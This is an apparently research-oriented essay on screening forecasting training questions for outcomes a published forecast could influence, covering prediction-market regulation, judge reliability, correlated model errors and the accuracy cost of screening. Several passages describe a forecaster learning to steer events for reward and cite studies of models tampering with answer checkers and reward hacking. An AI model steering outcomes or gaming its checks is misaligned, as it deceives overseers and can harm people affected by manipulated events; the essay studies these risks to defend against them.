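In July 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica released a poll of the Senate race in Michigan. It put the musician Kid Rock, who had hinted that he might run, ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. News sites repeated the result. Harry Enten of FiveThirtyEight later found little sign that the firm was a genuine pollster and reported evidence linking it to traders on PredictIt, who could profit if a surprising poll moved prices there.

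Of these cases, this one is closest to the problem an influence screen is meant to address, because the tool was a published estimate of what voters would do. The apparent target was the price, and there is no evidence that the poll changed the election. Kid Rock never ran, but a poll like this could plausibly have encouraged him to run or brought him donors. A question about whether he would enter the race was much easier to influence than one about who would win it.

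A CFTC staff letter to a New Zealand university let PredictIt operate without registering as an exchange, so it didn't have to certify its contracts. Certification probably wouldn't have helped, because a Senate election has millions of voters and an official count, and so looks safe on both points that CFTC staff now stress.

### What an influence screen could borrow

The September presumption would also work well for forecasting questions. A developer could treat every question about one person's words or attendance as influenceable unless whoever wants to keep it shows that the forecast won't reach that person or won't matter to them. Staff's insistence on assessing each data source separately would be useful too, because a model that writes questions from a template can easily attach a weak source to hundreds of them.

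Exchanges consider a contract safer when its outcome depends on many people, but that reasoning would not carry over to screening forecasting questions. Randall contrasts mention markets with contracts on election results and aggregate sports scores, which no single person controls. By the same reasoning, a contract on a bank run looks fairly safe, because a trader can't bribe a hundred thousand depositors. A developer who copied the exchanges' approach would therefore screen questions about what a podcast host will say more strictly than questions about bank runs, where a published forecast could do far more harm.

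The CFTC also differs from someone screening forecasting questions in that it wants prices to affect what people do. Its June proposal quotes a 1976 advisory committee, which praised futures prices because they "guide production, storage, and consumption decisions". If a high price for next autumn's corn persuades farmers to plant more, the extra corn will bring the price down. A commodities regulator would see this as the market working as intended, but someone screening for influence needs to flag a question about the autumn price because the forecast is self-defeating.

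Exchanges also have a commercial reason to be lenient. They certify that their own questions are safe, but they earn money from trading, so they want to list the questions people most want to bet on. In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Lawfare, 2026), Shaw accuses "industry-friendly regulators" of misapplying the law. The CFTC proposes to count strong demand in a contract's favour when it considers a ban, because traders might otherwise move to foreign markets with less supervision. A developer that screened its own training questions would face a similar conflict of interest if customers were paying for forecasts on the subjects most likely to be flagged.

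Exchanges can reply that listing is only the first check. Federal law also requires them to watch trading and prevent manipulation, and in the YouTube case, as Willkie Farr & Gallagher note, Kalshi itself discovered that the trader was an editor for the channel. This makes a quick decision at the listing stage easier to defend, but how much easier depends on how many cases the exchanges miss, which nobody knows. CFTC staff worry that surveillance tools built for traditional derivatives will rarely detect trading by people close to a speaker. Randall adds that the agency's enforcement division has had fewer than 100 people.

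A developer could rely much less on later checks than an exchange can. Kalshi's investigators have account names, trade times and profits to trace. But when a published forecast that a bank will fail frightens its depositors, there may be no suspicious trade to investigate. If the bank then fails, the training data will contain only a correct forecast, with no sign that the forecast contributed to the failure.

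## How reliable an influence screen can be

Each forecasting question resolves once, after one forecast. If a newspaper prints a forecast of 0.9 that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails, nobody can observe what would have happened after a forecast of 0.1. The influence slope compares those two outcomes, so it cannot be measured from any record of the event, and a developer has no known correct answers to check a screen against.

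Some of an influence screen's false alarms are easy to recognise, since a flag on an earthquake question is always a mistake. Misses, the questions it passes even though a forecast could change the outcome, are much harder to recognise. Developers of spam filters can open the messages that got through and count the spam, but the questions an influence screen misses look ordinary and have ordinary outcomes. The evidence about misses therefore has to be indirect.

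### Substitutes for an answer key

A developer could choose at random which forecasts to publish and then compare how the events turn out. This test comes closest to the definition of influence. But in the earlier straight-line example, publishing an honest forecast leaves the event's probability unchanged, so the comparison would show no effect even at a slope of 0.6. To measure the slope, the developer has to randomise the published probability.

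Detecting a slope of 0.1 by randomly publishing forecasts of 0.1 or 0.9 would take about 1,200 questions, assuming events near even odds and the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The developer would also have to publish hundreds of forecasts it knows to be wrong. Randomly moving honest forecasts up or down by 5 points is easier to defend, but it would take nearly 80,000 questions because the effect would be only one percentage point.

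Rounding is a gentler option because nobody has to publish a false number. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, a predictor's effect can be identified if it has a limited set of outputs. If a developer publishes only multiples of 10%, an internal forecast of 64.9% appears as 60% and one of 65.1% appears as 70%, although the two cases are almost the same. But the developer would need tens of thousands of questions with forecasts close to the rounding points, and would have to keep a record of every forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list better tests for this kind of effect as an open research problem.

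Trials also have two limitations that more data won't remove. First, they estimate an average slope, and an average of 0.02 could mean that every question is slightly influenceable or that one in fifty has a slope of 1 and the rest have a slope of 0. Second, they usually assume that a forecast affects only its own question. If it affects other questions, outcomes in the comparison group shift too, and the trial will understate the influence.

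Natural experiments, such as FiveThirtyEight's faulty election-night forecast in 2018, are free and deceive nobody. But they are rare, and researchers tend to notice them because they had a visible effect. Labels based on such cases would probably overstate how much forecasts matter in general, and would be of little use for judging the influence of forecasters without a large audience.

Expert opinions about causal effects are hard to verify. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) gave three economists a small version of a test for language models, which asked them to predict a published study's finding given the result of a related study. The economists were right 70.0% of the time, about the same as the commercial models' average of 68.9%. When the researchers replaced the related result with a wrong one, without warning, the economists' accuracy fell to 23.3%, compared with 50.3%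 for the models. Each economist answered only ten questions per task, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the drop suggests that experts rely heavily on whatever finding they have just read, which is a reason to hide the model judge's reasoning from reviewers at first.

Developers could also use language models to simulate how readers would react to a forecast. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,052 Americans with simulations of the same people in five social science experiments. Simulations based only on demographic details overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. With two-hour interviews and survey answers added, the factor was still 4.9. In one experiment, the real participants showed no significant effect, but the demographic simulations showed a significant positive effect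 and the survey-based simulations showed a significant negative one.

If influence slopes were inflated as much, a simulated slope of 0.1 would correspond to a real one of about 0.02, so a screen that relied on simulated readers would raise many false alarms. But the simulations ranked the five experiments well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects for the richest version. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses proposals to use simulations mainly for relative comparisons, which seems the right use here too. A developer could use simulated readers to decide which questions an expert should review, without relying on the simulated effect sizes. Even the ranking may be unreliable for questions about bank runs, because Park and colleagues' simulated people made more coldly rational choices in economic games than the real people did, and giving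 the simulations richer information about those people did not help.

### The nearest measurements

No one has published an error rate for an influence screen. The closest figures for forecasting questions come from Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, whose outside experts accepted 75.2% of the questions they rated. An expert resolved 100 questions by hand, and from those the team estimates that 3.9% of its questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that its automated resolver is wrong about 4.9% of the time (1.6% to 9.8%).

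Those are good results for an automated system, but they are little evidence of how reliable a screen for influence would be. The expert could settle each question by finding the right document, but no document records what a committee would have done after a different forecast. The system also caught only one of the three questions, out of 100, that should have been annulled, a weakness on rare faults that can't be seen in the overall error rate. Three cases are too few for a firm estimate, but an influence screen would also have to find a small minority of bad questions, and high overall accuracy would not show that it can.

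Careful people also miss faults that are visible in a question's text. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined published question sets that researchers had restricted to questions that had already resolved. One question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a model given this selection rule can answer correctly without forecasting. At least 3.8% of one set and 10% of another had faults of this sort. Influence is harder to spot because the screener has to predict how people will behave, not just reason about dates.

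Judgements about software offer a better comparison, because researchers can check them by running the code. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for coding tasks whose tests would accept a wrong solution and so reward a model for it. An audit using Claude Sonnet 4 found this flaw in 22.4% of 49 tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure for the same tasks was 57.8%, so a low count may only mean that the auditor was weak. Rajan also asked a model judge whether newly written tests would block the wrong solutions. Even after a filter had removed unusable tests, 16 (38%) of the 42 approvals that could be checked by running the code were wrong.

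An influence judge would face a harder task and would have nothing to run. The best evidence on its likely errors comes from *EconCausal*, which draws on 2,595 published studies in economics and finance. Lee and colleagues gave 19 models the setting of a study and asked which effect the study had reported. The best model was right about 84% of the time. But when a study had reported no significant effect, the models were right only 19.16% of the time on average, because they usually predicted an effect. Some of those predictions may still have been correct, since a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect. A judge that overpredicted effects in this way would flag many harmless questions.

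Even the 84% may overstate how well the models would judge influence. The test gives them the setting and names both the cause and the outcome, while an influence judge has to work out for itself who will read the forecast and what they might do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) similarly criticizes causal tests in general for supplying the information needed without requiring models to judge whether the evidence supports a causal claim in the first place.

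When nobody knows the right answer, researchers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies in which model judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The figure depends on how researchers count agreement. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

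Raw agreement is especially misleading when most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Among 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on one standard test. An influence screen would have the same problem: if 5% of questions are influenceable, a judge that passes every question is right 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

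### Counting flags, misses and hours

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 questions are influenceable, and that the screen has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the influenceable questions) and a specificity of 90% (it passes 90% of the rest). Both rates are generous given the evidence above.

The screen then flags 450 of the 500 influenceable questions and misses 50. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 harmless ones, so only 32% of the 1,400 flagged questions are influenceable. The developer keeps the other 8,600 questions, including the 50 influenceable ones the screen missed.

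| Truly influenceable | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Correct flags | Missed | Misses among kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 1,400 | 32% | 50 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 70% | 90% | 1,300 | 27% | 150 | 1.7% |
| 5% | 90% | 99% | 545 | 83% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 1,080 | 8% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 2,600 | 69% | 200 | 2.7% |

A more precise judge would wrongly reject hundreds fewer harmless questions but miss just as many influenceable ones. The share of questions that are influenceable matters as much as the judge's quality, and nobody has measured that share. It would also change with how forecasts are to be released and with the slope the developer chooses as a cut-off.

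Reviewing all 1,400 flagged questions would take about 303 person-hours at 13 minutes each, the average for FutureSearch's expert, and twice that with two reviewers per question. The review would recover many of the 950 false alarms, but it can't find the 50 misses because the screen didn't flag them. The developer has to check a random sample of the questions that passed to look for those.

If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen questions and find no influenceable ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If the true share were 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 would contain no influenceable questions only about 5% of the time. Among 8,600 questions, there could still be eight or nine influenceable questions that the screen missed. The audit would take one reviewer 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks.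 Reviewing 300 questions and finding no influenceable ones would take 65 hours and put the limit at 1%, which is too high to distinguish a good screen from a mediocre one.

With the screen assumed here, the larger audit should contain about 17 of the 50 misses. If the reviewers find none, either the screen is much better than expected or they can't recognise a miss. The calculation assumes that they recognise every miss. If they recognise only half, finding none in an audit of 3,000 questions supports a limit of only 0.2%, and if they overlook the same questions as the judge, it supports no limit. If reviewers also wrongly flag 1% of harmless questions, they will report about 30 false misses alongside the 17 real ones.

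A developer could test the reviewers and the judge by planting questions that specialists agree are strongly influenceable, much as airports test their scanners with fake weapons. The test would probably overstate the screen's reliability, because it would cover only the kinds of influence that specialists have already thought of.

### Why the misses would resemble each other

A judge that must name a path from forecast to outcome will do best on paths that people have written about, such as bank runs and bandwagon voting, which many textbooks cover. It is much less likely to know that the chair of a small standards committee reads a particular newsletter and dislikes being predictable. Misses should therefore be concentrated among questions with obscure causal paths.

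*Caliper* (2026) gives some experimental support for this. It tested nine language models on causal reasoning problems and on versions with different words but the same causal structure. The models did worse on the reworded versions, mainly on questions about the average effect of a cause. The gap shrank sharply when the problems used made-up words, which have no familiar associations. On the other problems, three changes to the instructions did not close the gap. *Caliper* concludes that much of the models' apparent skill at causal reasoning is memory of which words go together. It tested only open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, so the best commercial models may do better.

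A second judge helps less than an independent one would, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges choose the better of two answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors. Using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation, they calculated that the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

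The best models were more accurate, but their errors were less independent. Three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

That correlation would undo most of the benefit of adding a second judge to an influence screen. If two judges each miss 10% of influenceable questions and their errors are independent, both would miss 1%, or 5 of the 500. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 6%, or 30. Nobody knows the correlation for judgements about influence, but it could easily be this high, because the judges learned from much the same text about how forecasts affect people.

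Using judges from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from one company and those from several. Both report that accurate models tend to share errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors grow more alike as models become more capable. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model.

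Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading judges alone (93.3%). A screen could instead flag a question if any judge names a believable way for the forecast to change the outcome, which would catch more influence but also raise more false alarms.

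If the model that writes the questions fails to detect that one depends on the wording of a single official's press release, a judge model trained on similar text may fail to detect it too. Hundreds of questions with the same flaw can then pass the screen. People with direct experience of the institutions involved are probably the best check, since they are less likely to miss the same things.

### Whether a few misses matter

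Misses matter mainly in live training with published forecasts, where the harm depends on whether the model can tell which questions it can influence.

Fifty missed questions of the same kind are more dangerous than fifty scattered ones. In the earlier example with an underlying probability of 0.3 and a slope of 0.6, forecasting 0 improved the expected Brier score by 0.09. If the slope is zero, the same forecast worsens it by 0.09. A model that lowered every such forecast to 0 would gain on 50 missed questions and lose on 8,550 harmless ones, so training would quickly discourage this. But a model that did this only on questions about one kind of committee could gain every time if those were the questions the screen had missed, although GRPO would reward only a small part of that gain.

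Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how far reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, spreads beyond the tasks used in training. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on unseen coding problems that could be passed only by cheating, but rose only slightly on less similar tasks. By analogy, a forecaster that learned to steer one kind of committee might try it on similar committees but not on elections. The training used only tasks chosen because they could be hacked, though, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a few such tasks were mixed in with thousands of sound ones.

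In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller dose. Their models could solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checked the answer. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to tamper. The researchers then trained the other models to imitate about 15,600 worked solutions, about 1.2% of which involved tampering, before putting them through reinforcement learning. Two of these models then tampered more than 80% of the time, while others did so rarely or never. Larger doses generally made tampering appear sooner, and it carried over to other coding problems.

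That 1.2% is uncomfortably close to the 0.6% of misses in the example. But the models were copying finished examples of cheating, and every puzzle they later practised on offered the same loophole. A missed forecasting question doesn't show the model how to steer an event, so the model would have to learn that by trial and error on the few questions where steering works. Rajan also cites some reassuring evidence from a preregistered experiment on whether flawed coding tests spoil reinforcement learning, which found a difference of only 0.20 points on unseen problems. However, the experiment measured performance, which might not reveal steering because a forecaster that steers events could perform very well.

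The 8,550 harmless questions may not dilute the effect of the 50 bad ones, and could even strengthen it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where adding harmless training data strengthened the effect of the bad data. The researchers trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The trained model still never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the user was called Michael, and never otherwise.

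Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the ordinary lists supplied a contrast. The first set alone left it unclear whether the odd behaviour belonged to number lists in general or to Michael, and the ordinary lists showed that it belonged to Michael. When they removed the names, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried. More generally, they warn that checking training examples one at a time can underestimate what a model will learn from the whole set.

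An imperfect screen could produce a similar contrast. If it removes the obvious cases but misses one obscure kind, the remaining influenceable questions will share a recognisable feature that thousands of harmless questions lack. This is speculation, because Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with small language models that imitated examples, and didn't test reinforcement learning. The 50 misses here may also be too few to teach a model the habit. With 100,000 ordinary lists, the model needed about 500 German-influenced ones to pick it up. But a developer who trains on a million questions with the same screen would have 5,000 misses.

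Reviewers who audit the questions that passed should therefore count the misses and record the kind of influence in each and roughly how strong it is. Seventeen unrelated misses with slopes near 0.03 would be tolerable. If twelve of the seventeen were questions whose outcomes depended on the wording of a regulator's announcements, the developer should search the whole training set for questions of that kind and remove them before training.

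## Which questions screening removes

Removing every question about regulators' announcements might make a training set safer, but the model would get no practice on a subject that businesses care about. A careful screen would keep many questions about governments and companies, but it would remove most questions about elections and many about negotiations and what officials choose to say. This could tilt training somewhat towards questions that are low-stakes, slow or about the physical world, and produce a forecaster that is better on hurricanes than on politics.

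### Low-stakes, slow and physical

People act on forecasts that matter to them, so a forecast is more likely to affect the outcome when the stakes are high, but only if the people who care about the outcome can change it. A major earthquake can kill thousands of people, but no forecast can affect whether it happens. A forecast could also easily affect an outcome that hardly matters, such as whether a Google executive says "Banana" on an earnings call.

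A question can be "slow" because it concerns a slow process or because it resolves far in the future. A slow process is hard for a forecast to influence. If a question asks in October whether the EU will publish a regulation on scrapped cars by the end of December, the answer depends on a long legislative procedure that a forecast won't speed up. But a distant resolution date gives a forecast more time to affect the outcome. If the question is whether the same regulation will be in force in 2030, carmakers who read a confident forecast have years to lobby against the regulation.

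Screening tends to keep questions about slow processes with near deadlines. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asks whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer is almost always no. A model trained on many such questions may learn little more than to answer no.

The word "physical" fits better because nearly all questions about purely physical events would pass screening. But many questions about people would pass too, because forecasts don't affect how many goals footballers score and don't usually affect court timetables.

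### An estimate from FutureSearch's questions

Bosse and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort FutureSearch's 1,499 questions into 12 topics, which a language model then named. A developer who kept only the weather topic would have 84 questions, or 5.6%. Adding the sports and politics topic (97 questions) and the space launch topic (58) would make 239, or 15.9%, so screening by topic would still remove about 84% of the training set.

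A question's topic is a poor guide to whether a forecast could influence the outcome, though. The weather topic includes the question about how NOAA officials will describe the hurricane season. The sports and politics topic includes questions about Coco Gauff's award and whether at least 19 leaders will attend an Asia-Pacific summit. The topic rule would also discard a question about whether coal supplied at least 16% of US electricity in October, only because its topic is economics.

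Judging questions one at a time gives a better estimate. Bosse and colleagues print five examples for each topic, 60 in all. The table gives the results of screening them on the same assumptions as the eight earlier questions, with unclear cases counted as flags. These judgements are illustrative, and another reviewer would change several of them.

| Topic | Share before screening | Examples that pass | Share after screening | Flagged examples |
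|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory and policy actions | 22.5% | 5 of 5 | 32.1% | None |
| US government and public policy | 12.6% | 3 of 5 | 10.8% | Measles total; government shutdown |
| Macroeconomics and markets | 11.7% | 4 of 5 | 13.4% | StandardAero joining a share index |
| International security and diplomacy | 11.2% | 3 of 5 | 9.6% | NATO forces shooting down a Russian drone; the same for a crewed aircraft |
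| Court cases and investigations | 10.0% | 3 of 5 | 8.6% | A congressional inquiry; an arrest in Moldova |
| Gaza war diplomacy | 8.1% | 2 of 5 | 4.6% | Hostage release; early Israeli election; naval help for an aid flotilla |
| Sports and politics | 6.5% | 3 of 5 | 5.5% | Gauff's award; summit attendance |
| Hurricanes and extreme weather | 5.6% | 4 of 5 | 6.4% | NOAA's description of the season |
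| Iran nuclear oversight | 4.1% | 1 of 5 | 1.2% | Treaty withdrawal; inspectors' access; a Russian or Chinese declaration; a newly spotted tunnel |
| Space launches and regulation | 3.9% | 5 of 5 | 5.5% | None |
| COP30 climate talks | 1.9% | 4 of 5 | 2.2% | Pledges to a climate fund |
| Elections | 1.9% | 0 of 5 | 0% | All five |

Of the 60 examples, 37 pass. If the examples are typical of their topics, the screen would keep about 1,049 of the 1,499 questions, or 70%. This estimate is rough because there are only five examples per topic, and Bosse and colleagues chose them to show variety. Each example in the largest topic represents 67 questions, so changing one judgement there would change the estimate by 4.5 percentage points.

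Policy questions pass screening because a forecast is unlikely to move a large institution. One example is whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve an eye drug by the end of the year. The agency's reviewers look at trial results, and a published forecast of 0.9 doesn't add to those results. Others are whether the IMF will complete its reviews of loans to Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and whether a British bill on criminal sentencing will become law in time. Screening raises regulation's share of the questions from 22.5% to 32.1%, while weather's share rises by less than one percentage point. Based on these judgements, screening would shift training towards official procedure much more than towards the physical world.

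Some of the flagged questions are easy to overlook. One asks whether a news outlet or a group of independent analysts will publish satellite images showing a new tunnel entrance at an Iranian underground site. A confident forecast could prompt analysts to look for one, and a single published finding would settle the question. A forecast that a Moldovan politician will be arrested could prompt that politician to leave the country. A forecast that pledges to the climate fund will fall just short of $1.3 billion might persuade a government to make up the difference.

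Of the 23 flagged questions, six were included more out of caution than because a forecast could plausibly have a large effect. Two are about NATO shooting down Russian aircraft, and the others are about hostages, the aid flotilla, Iran's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty and inspectors' access to its sites. If reviewers passed all six, the screen would keep about 79% of the questions. A developer who accepts more risk can therefore reduce the tilt towards low-stakes questions.

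### Skews that are already there

No existing training set is a fair sample of the future, so a screened set should be compared with the sets developers already use. Paleka and colleagues describe how question sites reflect their users' tastes. Polymarket leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sport. Manifold, where anyone can create a market, has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?", an outcome that is very easy to influence. ForecastBench, a well-known test for AI forecasters, has 6,402 questions in their breakdown. Just over half concern security and defence, and nearly all of those come from a single database of armed conflicts.

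Training sets reflect the same preferences. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training environment from 1,568 Polymarket events. OpenForesight uses news articles, about 44% of them from *Forbes* and 32% from the *Hindustan Times*. Roughly 45% of its answers are people's names and 20% are locations. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on news biases the questions.

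The largest skew in forecasting datasets is probably towards the near future. FutureWorld trains only on events expected to resolve the next day. Chai and colleagues have a language model write questions that resolve three to seven days after the forecast. The system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) finds upcoming events in public calendars and schedules, also at short horizons. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports a median horizon of eight days for the Forecast-Dojo tasks on which it trains forecasting agents. Forecasts about distant events have the most time to affect outcomes, but these datasets contain few questions about such events for a screen to remove.

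Short horizons can also fill a dataset with weather questions. *Prediction Arena* (2026) had AI models trade on real prediction markets. Most of the contracts that settled were about weather, because Kalshi lists daily temperature and rainfall contracts that resolve quickly.

FutureWorld also discards roughly 36% of its questions because it can't resolve them on schedule. Sometimes a source publishes late, and sometimes the event is postponed or cancelled. This probably favours questions that rely on weather services and exchanges, which report punctually, over those that rely on ministries and courts. The cut is larger than the 30% estimated here for screening, and it has no safety benefit. Han and colleagues concede that it wastes potentially valuable training data, since some answers would become available a few days later. If the two cuts were independent, about 45% of the original questions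 would remain after both.

### What people want forecasts about

Evidence about what people ask forecasters is scarce, and none of these papers reports what paying customers ask. Chai and colleagues come closest to modelling demand. They had a language model write questions that readers of about 800 websites would "naturally ask", but these are only the model's guesses. Levy chose the most heavily traded Polymarket questions, which people have at least put real money on. But traders want something to bet on, and about half of the Polymarket questions in ForecastBench are about sport. If trading is the measure of demand, a screen would keep much of what people want.

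Developers expect people to use forecasts to make decisions. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Mantic says automated forecasting could improve decisions in government and across the economy. Chandak and colleagues mention uses in policy, corporate planning and financial risk. Bosse and colleagues suggest focusing future question sets on areas such as biosecurity, AI development and geopolitical stability. They also think questions about what would happen if a government adopted a policy would be especially valuable.

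One small clue about commercial use is that Bosse and colleagues took 500 of their starting texts from Stockfisher, an investment tool that forecasts company revenues for 2030 and 2035. Those horizons are far longer than any in the training sets described above. For a customer like Stockfisher, the usual practice of training on next-week events may matter more than anything a screen removes.

A forecast can be useful even if it can't change the outcome. A pharmacy chain might order stock because a forecaster expects the FDA to approve a drug, and the order won't affect the FDA's decision. The difficulty arises when the customer can also affect the event, as when a finance minister asks whether the country will default or a company asks whether its own product will launch on time. These customers have good reason to ask, but a screen would flag nearly all of their questions. Screening would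 therefore probably remove a larger share of powerful customers' questions than of curious readers' questions.

### What the tilt costs in accuracy

A developer can still use the model to answer the kinds of question that the screen removed, so the size of the drawback of screening depends on how well skill carries over from one kind to another. The published results are encouraging but inconclusive, because nobody has trained one forecaster with influenceable questions and another without them and compared the two.

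OpenForesight offers the broadest evidence that forecasting skill transfers. Chandak and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on 302 questions from five news outlets not used in training, and it got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. It also gave better-calibrated answers on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test factual knowledge and reasoning rather than forecasting, so practice on drug approvals may well help with forecasting elections. But the training articles covered geopolitics among other topics, so the model had practised on the kinds of question that a screen would remove.

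The same model became somewhat more consistent on questions about events as far ahead as 2028. The detailed results show 15% and 4% reductions in two measures of self-contradiction, although the paper's main text gives 44% and 19%. Even the larger reductions would not show that the long-range forecasts were accurate.

After eight days of training in FutureWorld, models did better in most subject areas. Han and colleagues infer that the training improved the models' general ability to gather information and reason. That is plausible, but the models had practised on a balanced mix of subjects. To test whether the improvement transfers to new subjects, the researchers would have to leave a subject out of training and then test the models on it.

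In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions that an automated system had generated from news, then tested it on 293 questions written by people on Metaculus. Its Brier score on the Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, a bigger gain than on new questions from the automated system (0.243 to 0.198). Again, the training questions included politics and corporate decisions.

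Two experiments come closer to testing the effect of removing questions. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) trained small models to estimate uncertain quantities in invented scenarios, with the correct answers computed by a program. Training only on sports scenarios reduced errors on healthcare scenarios, but training on sports, healthcare and general scenarios reduced them further. Similarly, a forecaster trained only on screened questions might gain some skill on the removed ones, but less than if it had practiced on them directly. But the healthcare answers followed from the program's assumptions, whereas an election depends on how voters behave.

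Chandak and colleagues removed questions by format rather than by subject. They trained one model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, another on 20,000 open-ended questions, and a third on 10,000 of each. On their adapted Brier score, where higher is better, the original model scored −0.009 on open-ended questions. Open-ended training raised this to 0.086, the mixture to 0.065, and yes-or-no training only to 0.004. But open-ended training alone did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

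That result is a reason not to assume that skill transfers automatically, although a change of subject may matter less than a change of format. FutureWorld's results are also more encouraging about format, because its models trained only on yes-or-no questions but improved on a benchmark that also included multiple-choice and numerical ones.

Losing variety is probably a bigger problem than losing volume, because automatically generated questions are cheap. Chandak and colleagues spent about $2,200 creating OpenForesight's training set. If a screen kept 70% of such questions, a developer would have to generate about 43% more to restore the original number. At the same price per question, the extra questions would cost less than $1,000, plus the cost of screening.

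### Reweighting the questions that remain

A developer can partly correct the tilt by giving more weight in training to the topics that lost the largest share of their questions. Each topic's weight is its share of questions before screening divided by its share afterwards. In the FutureSearch estimate, the weights would be about 3.5 for questions on Iran, 1.75 for Gaza and 0.7 for regulation.

Unequal weights make results noisier, because a few questions count for a lot. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the 1,049 surviving questions would be equivalent to about 910 equally weighted ones, though the formula is meant for averages and is only a rough guide to training. The added noise is small compared with the benefit of restoring the balance between topics.

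Reweighting cannot restore types of question that the screen removes entirely. All five election examples were flagged, so there may be no election questions left to weight. The problem is less obvious for Iran because some questions remain. The one remaining example is whether the UN's nuclear inspectors will state that they can again account for Iran's enriched uranium. Counting it 3.5 times would restore Iran's share of the training set but teach the model little about whether a government will leave a treaty.

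FutureWorld's method for balancing subjects has the same limit. It divides the day's quota as evenly as possible among the subjects that have questions, but can't take more questions from a subject than are available. Suppose there are ten subjects and a quota of 500, so each supplies 50 questions. If a screen left one subject with only 10, the other nine would supply about 54 each. If it left none, that subject would drop out of the calculation and the other nine would still look balanced.

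The system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* favours subjects and sources that earlier batches used less, but it too needs enough eligible questions. A developer should therefore record which kinds of question the screen removes, because a chart of the final training set could look balanced even if those kinds are missing.

### An experiment to measure the cost

A developer could measure how much screening reduces forecasting skill by training the same model on four versions of a retrospective question set: the full set, the questions that pass the screen, those questions reweighted by topic, and a random sample of the full set the same size as the screened set. Because the set is retrospective, any difference between the versions is a difference in forecasting skill. Comparing the full set with the random sample shows the effect of having fewer questions, and comparing the random sample with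 the screened set shows the effect of the skew in which questions remain.

All four models should then forecast the same later events, including ones the screen would flag, and flagged and unflagged questions should be scored separately. Testing only on unflagged questions could be misleading. As Paleka and colleagues point out, someone who always forecasts the base rate for a type of event gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 if it happens half the time, but 0.0475 if it happens 5% of the time. A test full of institutional deadlines that nearly always pass without action would therefore make a model look skilled even if it only forecast the base rate.

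The test would need to be fairly large. When Bosse and colleagues compared two forecasting methods on 500 questions, the Brier scores were 0.141 and 0.132, and the better method also had the lower score in 94.4% of random resamples of the data. This implies that the difference between the methods' scores on each question had a standard deviation of about 0.13. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 1,250 flagged questions. If the screen flags 30% of questions, the whole test set would need about 4,200.

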